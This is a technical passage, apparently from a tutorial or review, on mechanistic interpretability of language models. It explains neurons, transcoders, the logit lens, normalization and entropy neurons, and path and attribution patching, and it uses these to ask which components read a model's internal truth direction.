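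A gated neuron can also read the same direction twice. Llama's σ is the SiLU, which multiplies its input *z* by 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). If both *g*·*x* and *r*·*x* equal the truth value, the output is about 8.6 for a truth value of 3 and about 0.4 for −3. Judging from the weights whether a gated neuron reads a direction requires both dot products, and even then the sign of the effect may depend on the text.

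### Input directions and output directions

Researchers often describe an MLP layer as a store of keys and values, which are unrelated to the keys and values in attention heads. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of this description in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*. In the per-neuron view, each neuron's input weights are a key and its output weights are a value, and the layer adds up the values whose keys match the state. In the per-layer view, the activations of all the neurons together form one key, which the output matrix turns into a value. ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, relies on the per-layer view. It changes the output matrix so that the activations for a subject such as "Elon Musk" produce a new vector, and the edited fact need not be stored in any single neuron.

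On either view, the layer can write something quite different from what it reads. The neuron in the example reads along a mixture of the truth direction and the question direction. Its output weights might point along a direction that favours "yes", at right angles to both. After the layer runs, the stream contains the new vector and also the original truth value, unless some neuron has cancelled it. Removing the truth direction at that point would leave the new vector in place, even though the truth value helped to produce it.

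The phrase "the direction of an MLP feature" can therefore mean either an input direction or an output direction. Neurons whose output weights resemble the truth direction may write it to the residual stream. To find neurons that read it, a researcher needs to compare it with their input weights.

### Transcoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the per-neuron description less useful. Dunefsky and colleagues proposed transcoders in 2024 to address this. A transcoder is a much wider layer trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input, with a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive on any one text. Like a neuron, each unit, or feature, has an input vector *r* and an output vector *w*.

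Let an earlier transcoder feature have activation *z* and output vector *w*, and let a later one have input vector *r*. Leaving normalization aside, the later feature receives directly from the earlier one

*z*(*w*·*r*)

The activation *z* depends on the text, while the connection strength *w*·*r* depends only on the weights. An earlier feature with a connection strength of 0.4 and an activation of 2 contributes 0.8 to a later feature, and another with a strength of 0.2 and an activation of 3 contributes 0.6. If the later feature has a threshold of 1, it outputs 0.4 when both earlier features are active and 0 when only one is, so whether it responds still depends on the text.

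The same formula holds for ordinary neurons, so a transcoder's advantage is that its features are easier to interpret. The formula would not hold between features found separately in an MLP layer's input and output. An input feature could affect an output feature only through the layer's thousands of neurons, each of which is above its threshold on some texts and below it on others, so the connection strength would vary with the text. A transcoder avoids this because the nonlinearity lies inside each feature. Benz and colleagues add that the per-neuron and per-layer views coincide when units are sparse in this way.

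Three things limit what a connection strength can show. Normalization scales down the residual stream more when the state is larger, so the same feature then contributes less. A feature may also affect a later one at another position through attention heads, and that effect depends on where the heads attend. A transcoder only approximates the MLP, so a connection between two of its features is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers combine many such connections into attribution graphs, which they must then test on the model itself.

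### Direct effects on the logits

The unembedding is simpler than an MLP layer because it is linear: the logit of token *i* is the dot product of the token's vector *u*ᵢ with the normalized final state. If normalization divides the state by a fixed size *s*, adding an amount *a* of the truth direction *t* changes the logit by

*a*(*u*ᵢ·*t*)/*s*

This is the direction's direct effect on the token. After the softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of tokens *i* and *j* changes by a factor of

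exp(*a*(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)·*t*/*s*)

Suppose *s* is 1 and *t* has a dot product of 0.7 with the vector for "yes" and −0.4 with the vector for "no". Adding 2*t* raises the logit of "yes" by 1.4 and lowers that of "no" by 0.8. The ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" grows by a factor of exp(2.2), or about 9. If both dot products were 0.7, both logits would rise by 1.4 and the ratio would not change.

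A direction that raises every logit equally has no effect on the predictions, because the softmax cancels the change, just as it cancels a uniform change to an attention head's keys. A direction affects the predictions only by changing some tokens' logits relative to others. Researchers therefore often subtract the average token vector from the unembedding before they measure direct effects.

The unembedding also reads every position the same way. If a truth direction favoured "yes", it would do so at the end of "Paris is in France" even if no question followed, where "yes" is rarely a good continuation. A model would therefore probably keep truth values out of the directions that the unembedding reads until an MLP layer or attention head detects that the text calls for an answer.

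### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to a residual-stream vector from the middle of the network. This gives every token the score it would get if all the later layers were removed.

The final state is the intermediate state plus the outputs of later components, so the lens gives the intermediate state's direct contribution to the final logits, apart from the change in normalization. It leaves out whatever later components do in response to that state. People often treat the lens as a record of what the model would predict at each layer, which also assumes that intermediate layers already encode their predictions along the directions that the unembedding reads. If a truth value lay along a direction that only a later MLP layer read, the lens would not show it until that layer had moved it to a direction that the unembedding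 reads.

An example from Benz and colleagues shows how much the form of the information may matter. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, correctly continues "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". Under the logit lens, the first sign of this answer was the token "Cape", which entered the top ten at layer 39. "South" became the top token three layers later. When they used ROME at layer 17 to make the model answer "Germany" instead, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The edit apparently wrote something that the unembedding could read almost at once, while the model's own information about Musk stayed in another form for longer. For a prompt about the Space Needle in the same model, "Seattle" was among the top ten at layer 3, perhaps because the two names so often occur together. These are single examples, but they show that an answer need not appear under the lens at the layer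 where the model first has the relevant information.

### Normalization as a reader

The direct-effect formula treats the size *s* as fixed, but *s* depends on the whole state. In a simplified version of normalization, which divides a vector by its length, the state (3, 0) becomes (1, 0). Adding (0, 4) to the state before normalization gives (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The normalized first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.6, even though the first coordinate of the state is still 3.

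Now suppose the token vectors are (5, 0) for "yes" and (0, 0) for "no", so that neither token's logit depends directly on the second coordinate. The addition lowers the "yes" logit from 5 to 3 and leaves the "no" logit at 0, so the probability of "yes" falls from 99.3 to 95.3 per cent. The added vector has no direct effect on either logit, but it still makes the model less confident. Normalization therefore also reads the second coordinate, since its output changes when the state changes along it.

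The final normalization is unusual because its effect depends little on the sign of what it reads. Adding (0, −4) would also have lowered the first coordinate to 0.6, so if 4 meant "true" and −4 meant "false", both would have the same effect on "yes". The sign matters only if the state already has a component along the direction. Starting from (3, 1), adding (0, 4) brings the first coordinate to about 0.51, while adding (0, −4) brings it to about 0.71.

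LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. This removes anything that shifts all coordinates equally before it reaches an attention head, an MLP layer or the unembedding. A probe fitted to the raw state could therefore find a feature in that direction that no component can read.

If the size is held fixed, the calculation shows (0, 4) having no effect on the "yes" logit, when it actually lowers it by 2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured how large such errors are in GPT-2 small. On 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, it compared each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit, calculated with the size held fixed, with the change when the head's output was subtracted from the final state and the result normalized again. The average error was 49 per cent of the average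 true effect. The formula still gives a reasonable first estimate, but in a model with normalization, a small direct effect calculated this way is weak evidence that the end of the network ignores a direction.

### Neurons that act through normalization

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that some neurons work mostly this way. Others had already noticed neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer with very large output weights but little apparent effect on any particular token. This was puzzling because training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do little to reduce the loss. The neurons did affect the entropy of the predictions, meaning how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, so they became known as entropy neurons.

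Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of each of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with its average, on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in the model's loss (its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability), first with normalization responding as usual and then with its divisor held fixed. The change was much smaller with the divisor fixed. For 100 random neurons from the same layer, the two measurements did not differ significantly.

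The weights explain this. Although GPT-2 small's unembedding compares a 768-dimensional state with 50,257 token vectors, about a dozen directions in that state barely affect the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. They make the state larger without favouring any token, and normalization then shrinks everything else, as it shrank the second coordinate in the example.

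The researchers found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Normalization accounted for about 80 per cent of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. One possible reason for the difference is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The researchers compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. In the version with dropout, the unembedding's weakest directions came closer to having no direct effect on the logits.

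The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small seems to hedge against confident mistakes. It slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right, and prevented large losses when the model was confident and wrong. In one text, it reduced the loss when the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron was also very active when a passage repeated and the model was copying from the first occurrence. Limiting the neuron's activation to its average from the first occurrence reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent on artificial repetitions, and by up to 20 per cent on phrases that recur in ordinary text.

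To find the source of this activity, Stolfo and colleagues forced the most important induction head (induction heads continue repeated text) to attend only to the first token. The neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, the activation stayed at about 8. The neuron therefore seems to depend mostly on a general signal that text is repeating, and much less on which token comes next. But adding the same average output during the text's first occurrence had little effect, so the neuron probably also needs a second signal, like the neuron with the threshold.

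The induction heads also affected the entropy neurons indirectly. For five of the six neurons, the heads' outputs had no strong direct effect, and the direct effect often had the opposite sign from the overall effect. Components in between evidently changed the signal, so comparing the heads' write directions with the neurons' read directions would have been misleading about how they interact.

On a consumer-based theory, these neurons are plausible producers, and what they write could have content. Lowering the model's confidence helps when the top token is less probable than the model would otherwise predict, so the content might be roughly "this prediction is overconfident". But it is hard to name a single consumer. The unembedding barely reads these directions, and normalization, which does read them, has the same effect on confidence whatever the tokens are. The neuron's output improves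 the prediction only when both act on it. Designers also put normalization into transformers to stabilize training, so its purpose is probably not to regulate confidence.

Baroni and colleagues later tested how much this mechanism matters by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying divisor with a constant, one place at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, as expected if they work through normalization. The loss rose by only about 0.03 to 0.1 on text that resembled the original training data, and further training did not close the gap. However, the largest model became extremely overconfident on a few less familiar sequences, which raised its average loss on an unfiltered collection from 2.4 to 130 while the median barely changed. Normalization may help to prevent such rare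 failures, though removing it could have caused them in other ways.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after they learn to follow instructions, and reports that the entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B largely stayed the same. Any function these neurons have therefore probably dates from the original training on text. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines questions on which a model's stored knowledge conflicts with the text it is given. Removing the entropy neurons shifted some answers towards copying from the text. In Phi-1.5, the shift was larger than for almost all of 100 random sets of neurons. The shifts were small, from about 2 per cent in Pythia 1.4B to 6 per cent in Llama 3 8B, but they show that entropy neurons can affect which answer a model gives as well as how confident it is.

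Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is very uncertain, its predictions tend to approach the overall frequencies of tokens, and these neurons move them closer to or further from those frequencies. One neuron in Pythia 410M brought the predictions closer by suppressing common tokens, which the model was otherwise predicting more often than they occur. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that the neurons are instances of something more general, a single frequency direction that one can calculate from the unembedding and token counts without running the model. On this account, any component that writes along that direction can do what the neurons do.

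### Vectors added near the end of the network

Entropy neurons show what happens to one kind of vector at the end of a network. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied more generally how the rest of a network produces better answers when training adds only one fixed vector to the residual stream. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each layer in turn, they trained a vector by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and left the model's own weights unchanged.

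A vector added after the last layer passes only through the final normalization and the unembedding. In Qwen, it raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3 to 29.4 per cent, about half of the improvement from training all the weights, which raised the score to 43.8 per cent. In Llama, it raised the score from 11.7 to 14.7 per cent, a fifth of the improvement from full training, which reached 26.4 per cent.

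Under the logit lens, Qwen's last-layer vector matched the token "To" best, with a cosine of 0.37. The vector is the same at every position, but it mainly changed the first token of the answer because the softmax makes its effect depend on the other logits. If a vector multiplies the odds of "To" by 9, a token with a probability of 10 per cent rises to 50 per cent, while one with a probability of one in a million rises only to nine in a million. Putting "To" at the start of the unmodified model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the vector achieved, so most of the gain came from a better opening word. Llama's vector matched no token with a cosine above 0.12, but it mainly promoted "Step" as the first token, and starting with "Step" also helped the unmodified model. Training on a different set of problems led to the same two words.

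A vector added one layer earlier, after the penultimate layer, improved both models more than a last-layer vector did. It can act through the last layer's attention heads, through its MLP, or directly on the unembedding. Sinii and colleagues separated these routes by adding the same vector at later points. Adding it after the whole last layer, so that it passed only through the final normalization and the unembedding, helped about as much as a last-layer vector. Adding it after attention but before the MLP kept more than half of the full gain in Qwen and about 70 per cent in Llama, so the MLP was responsible for a large part of the improvement in both.

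The models differed in how attention supplied the rest of the gain. In Qwen, adding the vector to the queries or keys of any one head made little difference, but adding it to the values of one head recovered the full gain. Since this change has the same effect wherever the head attends, the head transformed the vector and passed it to the MLP. In Llama, no single head or projection accounted for the remaining gain, which suggests that several heads contributed together.

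Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors directly at the point between attention and the MLP. These did as well as the penultimate-layer vectors, scoring 38.8 per cent in Qwen and 19.9 per cent in Llama. The researchers take this as evidence that the original vectors largely bypass attention. The result shows that attention isn't necessary for the gain, but a new vector could achieve the same score in a different way, so it doesn't establish how the original Llama vector worked.

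In Qwen, the route through the MLP changed the first word and also promoted words about process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", along with line breaks and the symbols that begin a comment in code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this may keep the model from ending its reasoning too early, but they did not test this.

Some of the reported improvement may just reflect less random answers. The scores so far come from sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probability. When the unmodified Llama always chose the most likely token instead, it scored 21.5 per cent, more than the 20.1 per cent it scored with sampling and the penultimate-layer vector. When Llama always chose the most likely token, the penultimate-layer vector raised its score only to 23.1 per cent, and the last-layer vector raised it to 21.6. Qwen's improvement was much more robust,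 from 24.8 per cent to 39.6 with the penultimate-layer vector and 38.7 with the last-layer one.

Normalization also mattered here. Vectors after Qwen's layers 23 and 24 reached about 21 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for layer 22. Training a vector just after the normalization at the start of layer 25 largely removed this deficit. This result locates the problem in the normalization but does not explain it.

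In Qwen, vectors at all layers but the last produced similar average changes by the end of the model, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between any two layers. These changes had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the last-layer vector, so vectors at earlier layers did not work by turning into the later ones. The last-layer vector has to produce its effect through the unembedding alone, while the others can also act through at least one MLP layer.

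Vectors trained at all layers together often worked in related models too. Vectors from the smaller base version of Qwen2.5 gave its instruction-following version 94 per cent of the gain that version got from its own vectors. The components that read these vectors evidently still did so after the additional training. However, vectors from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model slightly harmed the corresponding instruction-following model.

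In all these experiments, reinforcement learning fitted a vector to the existing components that read it, without adapting those components to the vector. On Millikan's account, the MLP and the unembedding therefore read the vector but are not yet its consumers, no matter how much the model's accuracy depends on it. They could still be consumers of a similar state that the model produced and used during its original training, if the vector imitates such a state.

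## Experiments that show which component uses a direction

Sinii and colleagues could locate the components that use an added vector by inserting it at later and later points in the network. It is harder to find the components that use a truth value the model computes itself, because the value stays in the residual stream and every later component receives it. Suppose a researcher removes the truth direction after layer 10 and the model stops answering "yes" and "no" correctly. Some later component must have responded to the change, but the removal altered the input to every later attention head and MLP layer, and to the unembedding, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

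### Removing a direction from one reader's input

Path patching changes what one chosen reader receives while every other reader receives the original state. For a direction with unit vector *u* and a reader *r*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and record the state *h* that *r* takes as its input.
2. Subtract (*h*·*u*)*u* from a copy of that state, as in ordinary ablation.
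3. Compute *r*'s output from the copy and add it to the stream in place of *r*'s original output. The stream itself keeps the truth value.
4. Let the later layers run on the result, and measure the change in the model's output, for instance in the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

An attention head can read a direction through its queries, keys or values, so each of the three needs a separate test. To test the keys or values, the researcher changes only the copy of the residual stream that feeds them, at the statement's position. The test for queries changes their copy at the position where the model answers.

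Suppose the truth value is 1. A head doubles it and writes the result. A later MLP layer adds the truth value to the head's output and writes the sum. The logit difference is the total of what the two components write.

| Change | Head writes | MLP layer writes | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Direction removed from the whole stream | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed from the head's input only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
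| Removed from the head's input, with the MLP layer's output held fixed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Removed from the MLP layer's input only | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Removing the direction from the whole stream has a total effect of 5. Path patching shows that 4 of this comes from the head reading the direction and 1 from the MLP layer reading it directly. Holding the MLP layer fixed then splits the head's 4 into a direct effect of 2 on the logits and an indirect effect of 2 through the MLP layer. The effects add up exactly only because everything in the example is linear.

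Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method by expanding the network into a tree in which every component that uses a state gets its own copy of it. They call these components consumers, though the method only tests whether they respond. The usual account of induction heads is that they take their queries and values directly from the token embeddings and their keys from a previous-token head. The paper tested this in a two-layer model without MLP layers by replacing everything else the induction heads received with activations from unrelated text. The account explained only 28 per cent of the heads' effect on the loss. Allowing more connections raised this to 74 per cent. Some of the added connections came from first-layer heads that attend mostly to their own position and so provide a second version of the token's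 identity. One induction head also copied earlier tokens of kinds that often recur, even when the text was not repeating a sequence.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* and used it to find the circuit in GPT-2 small that continues "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They paired each sentence with a version with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. On the original sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name.

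"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the logits. For each head, it replaced the head's contribution to the final state with its output on the three-name version of the prompt, and left the other heads' outputs unchanged. Patching three heads, the mover heads, sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching two others raised it, which means they normally work against the correct name. The same test on the mover heads' queries identified four inhibition heads. Testing the inhibition heads' values identified four earlier heads, two that attend to the first occurrence of the repeated name and two induction heads. Testing the induction heads' keys identified previous-token heads.

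Each test took four runs of the model. The first two recorded its activations on the two sentences. The third computed the input the reader would receive if only the sending head's output came from the three-name version, and the fourth supplied that input only to the reader. Because the third run recomputed the MLP layers, a "direct" effect here means one that passes through no other head. An MLP layer could still have transformed the sender's output before it reached the reader.

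Patching also gave some evidence about what the inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the names had changed places, or in which the names were different. The logit difference came out at roughly

2.31*p* + 0.99*n*

where *p* is 1 if the heads signal the repeated name's original position and −1 if they signal the other name's position. The number *n* is 1 if they signal the repeated name itself, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured difference was −3.16, so the model now preferred the wrong name by about as much as it had preferred the right one. The mover heads therefore depended more on where the repeated name had first stood than on which name it was.

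### Scoring every connection at once

Patching each component separately soon becomes impractical. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a text of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024). Researchers therefore estimate the effects using gradients, which training already computes.

Let *M* be the measured output, and let *g*ᵣ be the gradient of *M* with respect to what reader *r* receives. If a writer's output changes by δ, the estimated effect through *r* is δ·*g*ᵣ. Removing a direction changes the input by −(*h*·*u*)*u*, so its estimated effect through *r* is

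−(*h*·*u*)(*u*·*g*ᵣ)

In the example with the head and the MLP layer, *u*·*g*ᵣ is 4 for the head and 1 for the MLP layer, so the estimates are −4 and −1, which are exact. One backward pass gives *g*ᵣ for every reader. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) could therefore score every connection in a network with two forward passes, one on each of two contrasting texts, and one backward pass.

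Real networks are not linear, so the estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the effects of actual patching and tended to be about twice the true size. Still, Syed and colleagues recovered two of three previously known circuits better by ranking connections with these gradient-based estimates than by using ACDC, an automated search that patches connections one at a time. On the documentation task, they did better still by using the estimates to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

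A nearly saturated softmax is one cause of error in gradient estimates. Suppose a head attends to one of two tokens with a weight of 0.99995 because that token's score is 10 higher. If removing the truth direction from its key lowers the score by 10, the weight falls to 0.5. But the gradient is almost 0 before the change, so a gradient estimate gives a fall of only 0.00045. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax for each changed query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after the softmax.

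They also found that estimates can be wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true effect is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 per cent too large, the total becomes 10 − 9.9, or 0.1, and the component seems not to matter. To reduce these errors, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They then actually patch the highest-ranked components, which removes false positives.

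The softmax correction deals with queries and keys, which feed straight into a nonlinear function. For the outputs of heads and neurons, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds. They add the next term of the Taylor series,

effect ≈ *g*·δ + ½δᵀ*H*δ

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, and they can compute this term without constructing the whole matrix. For large changes, they divide δ into several steps. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

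| Model and task | Gradient only | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On GPT-2's indirect-object task, a head known to detect repeated tokens had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by gradient. One corrected step moved it up to 12th. On factual recall, however, the error stays at about half the range even after five steps, so a researcher studying true and false statements this way should expect to do a lot of real patching. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second term relative to the first as a warning sign. On Pythia 410M, it flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the estimates it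 flagged had smaller errors.

Gradient-based scores also fail if the measured output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions. This divergence has its minimum, 0, in the unchanged model, so its gradient there is 0 and every connection gets a score of 0. Syed and colleagues note that using a logit difference avoids this. Another refinement, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) attributes to Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the original and the changed state.

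Benchmarks suggest that methods that need little compute are good at finding circuits. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on four tasks and five models. Gradient attribution and methods that learn which connections they can switch off did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used the same benchmark and reports that it helped to combine methods and to filter out components whose effects were unstable. But the benchmark scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that automated scores pick out components without showing what they do.

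### Attribution graphs and attention

The scores so far apply to whole heads, layers or neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws graphs between interpretable features. It replaces a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single text, the method holds the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed and adds error terms to make up for what the transcoders miss. Each feature's input is then a linear sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. The edges leaving a truth feature would show what reads it.

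These graphs describe the replacement model more directly than the original model. Without the error terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graphs by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and checking whether the predicted features change.

Fixing the attention weights also hides any effect a feature has through queries and keys. In the earlier two-token example, a truth value in the first token's key raised attention on that token from 0.5 to 0.75, which raised the head's output from 4 to 6. An attribution graph treats the 0.75 as a constant and attributes the whole output of 6 to the value of 8 that the head copied. The graph has no edge from the truth feature through this head, although removing the feature would lower the output by 2.

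Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting up the attention score. If the query position contains features with activations *a*ₖ and directions *d*ₖ, and the key position contains features with activations *b*ₗ and directions *e*ₗ, the score is, apart from error terms,

Σₖₗ *a*ₖ*b*ₗ(*d*ₖᵀ*Be*ₗ)

where *B* again combines the query and key weights. Each term belongs to one pair of features. In the example, the pair that consists of the truth feature and some feature of the question would account for the extra ln 3. The number of pairs grows quickly, since 100 active features at each position make 10,000 of them. The terms also explain the score rather than the attention weight, so a researcher must compare them with the terms for competing positions.

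### Models with few connections

The components that use a direction would be easier to find if fewer components were connected to it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. In an ordinary MLP layer with 8,000 neurons, every neuron takes at least some input from each coordinate of the residual stream, but at that level of sparsity only about eight would.

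Gao and colleagues then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do each of a set of simple tasks when they fixed everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that performed equally well on the training objective. One circuit determines whether a Python string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head in a later layer reads the first neuron's output through its keys, which directs its attention to the opening mark. It reads the second neuron's output through its values and copies it to the end of the string. The circuit has so few weights that researchers can trace these connections by hand and confirm them by ablation.

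Even in these sparse models, normalization depends on every coordinate, so a list of readers has to include it. The models were also small and took much more compute to train than ordinary models of the same ability. A sparse model might also solve a task differently from a dense one. Adhikari makes a similar comparison on a smaller scale, using a two-layer model with one head per layer. Only the second head's queries, keys and values and the unembedding can read what the first head writes, and the second head relied mainly on its queries and keys. GPT-2 small needs a much longer chain of heads for the natural-language version of the same puzzle. Adhikari suspects this is partly because GPT-2 small has many other tasks to learn.

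### Redundant readers and self-repair

Path patching one reader at a time can miss redundant readers. Suppose two heads read the truth direction, and the model's output is the larger of their outputs. If both heads output 1, removing the direction from only one head's input leaves the model's output at 1, but removing it from both inputs lowers the model's output to 0.

The remedy is to remove the direction from several readers at once, or to remove it from all of them and then restore it to one. In the example, restoring it to either head alone returns the output to 1. Both removal and restoration are worth testing, because each can miss readers that the other detects. If the output were min(*r*₁, *r*₂), restoring the direction to one head would leave the output at 0, but removing it from just one head would reduce the output to 0 and show that the head matters.

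Testing every combination of readers is impractical when there are many, since 20 readers form over a million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by disabling some of its heads in both the circuit and the whole model, then comparing how the two performed. The two performed similarly when the researchers chose the heads at random or by type. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two differing by up to 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit was evidently missing components that the model could use. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a similar problem in networks where identical components vote. Any majority reproduces the result, so an explanation can predict the output perfectly while omitting nearly half of the readers.

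In self-repair, later components change their behaviour because of the ablation. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little before took over. They suspected that training with dropout caused this, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a language model trained without dropout.

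Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. Compensation was common but rarely complete, and it varied widely between texts. Some of it came from the final normalization, which scales up the remaining state when removing a head's output makes that state smaller. In some cases this rescaling made up for as much as 30 per cent of the head's direct effect.

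A researcher can detect self-repair by ablating a head twice, once normally and once with the later components held at their original outputs. If the head contributes 3 to the logit difference and a backup head adds 2 when the first is ablated, normal ablation lowers the logit difference by only 1. With the backup head held fixed, the logit difference falls by 3. The comparison also shows which components compensate. A backup head may not respond to the truth direction in the intact model, in which case it reads the direction only under ablation.

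### Dormant pathways and unfamiliar states

Patching can also produce an effect through a component that doesn't normally use the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens when one swaps a state's value along a direction. Suppose the first coordinate of a state holds the truth value, which no later component reads. The second coordinate is 0 on all ordinary text, but a later head would respond to a nonzero value there. A true statement gives the state (1, 0), and a false one gives (−1, 0).

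Now swap the value along the diagonal *v* = (1, 1)/√2. If *h* is the state for the true statement and *h*\* the state for the false one, the result is

*h* + ((*h*\* − *h*)·*v*)*v* = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The head now receives −1 along a coordinate where it has always received 0, and the model's answer may flip. If it does, the patch has opened a dormant pathway, although the head appears to read the truth value. Makelov and colleagues found directions that behave like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. A search for the direction that changes the output most can easily find one.

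Their remedy is to remove the part of *v* that the reader ignores and swap along the rest. Here the rest is (0, 1), and the two states don't differ along it, so the effect disappears. When the reader does use the feature, the effect remains. In the first section's example, a writer added the feature along (1, 0) and a reader projected the stream onto (1, −1). Swapping along (1, −1) changes that reader's input by exactly as much as swapping along (1, 0), even though half of the vector (1, 0) lies in a direction that the reader ignores.

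Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied to Makelov and colleagues that their definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that everyone would accept. They attributed the reported cases to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Since write and read directions often differ, an ignored component alone is no reason to reject a direction. Testing whether the effect survives without that component is still useful, and it is easiest for a single reader, whose weights determine what it ignores. Distributed alignment search, the widely used supervised search for directions that Wu and colleagues were defending, did best in *MIB* at locating variables within a model's states.

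Ablation can also create internal states unlike any that occurred in training. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", after which the model normally predicts another number with a probability of 88 per cent. When they added random noise to the number's embedding and passed the result to all heads, this probability fell to 27 per cent, but it stayed at 88 per cent when they substituted a different number. Two heads appeared to matter when the researchers used noise but not when they used substitution, and they suggest that these heads help to detect that the token is a number at all.

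A similar difference could arise with truth. Subtracting the truth value may produce a state like that of a question or a meaningless phrase, which is neither true nor false. A head that detects whether the text makes a claim might respond to the subtraction but not to a swap between "true" and "false". Swapping values between matched statements is therefore the better test of whether a component distinguishes true from false.

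The result of path patching depends on how one matches the contrasting prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that different contrasting prompts for the same task can lead to different circuits. They propose a method that avoids contrasting prompts and looks for what the gradients of several sentences on the same task, averaged over paraphrases, have in common. On the indirect-object task, its ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. But the method considers only each head's value and output weights, so it can't show that a head reads a direction through its queries or keys. Repeating path patching with several kinds of contrast is a simpler safeguard.

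### Looking for the readers of a truth direction

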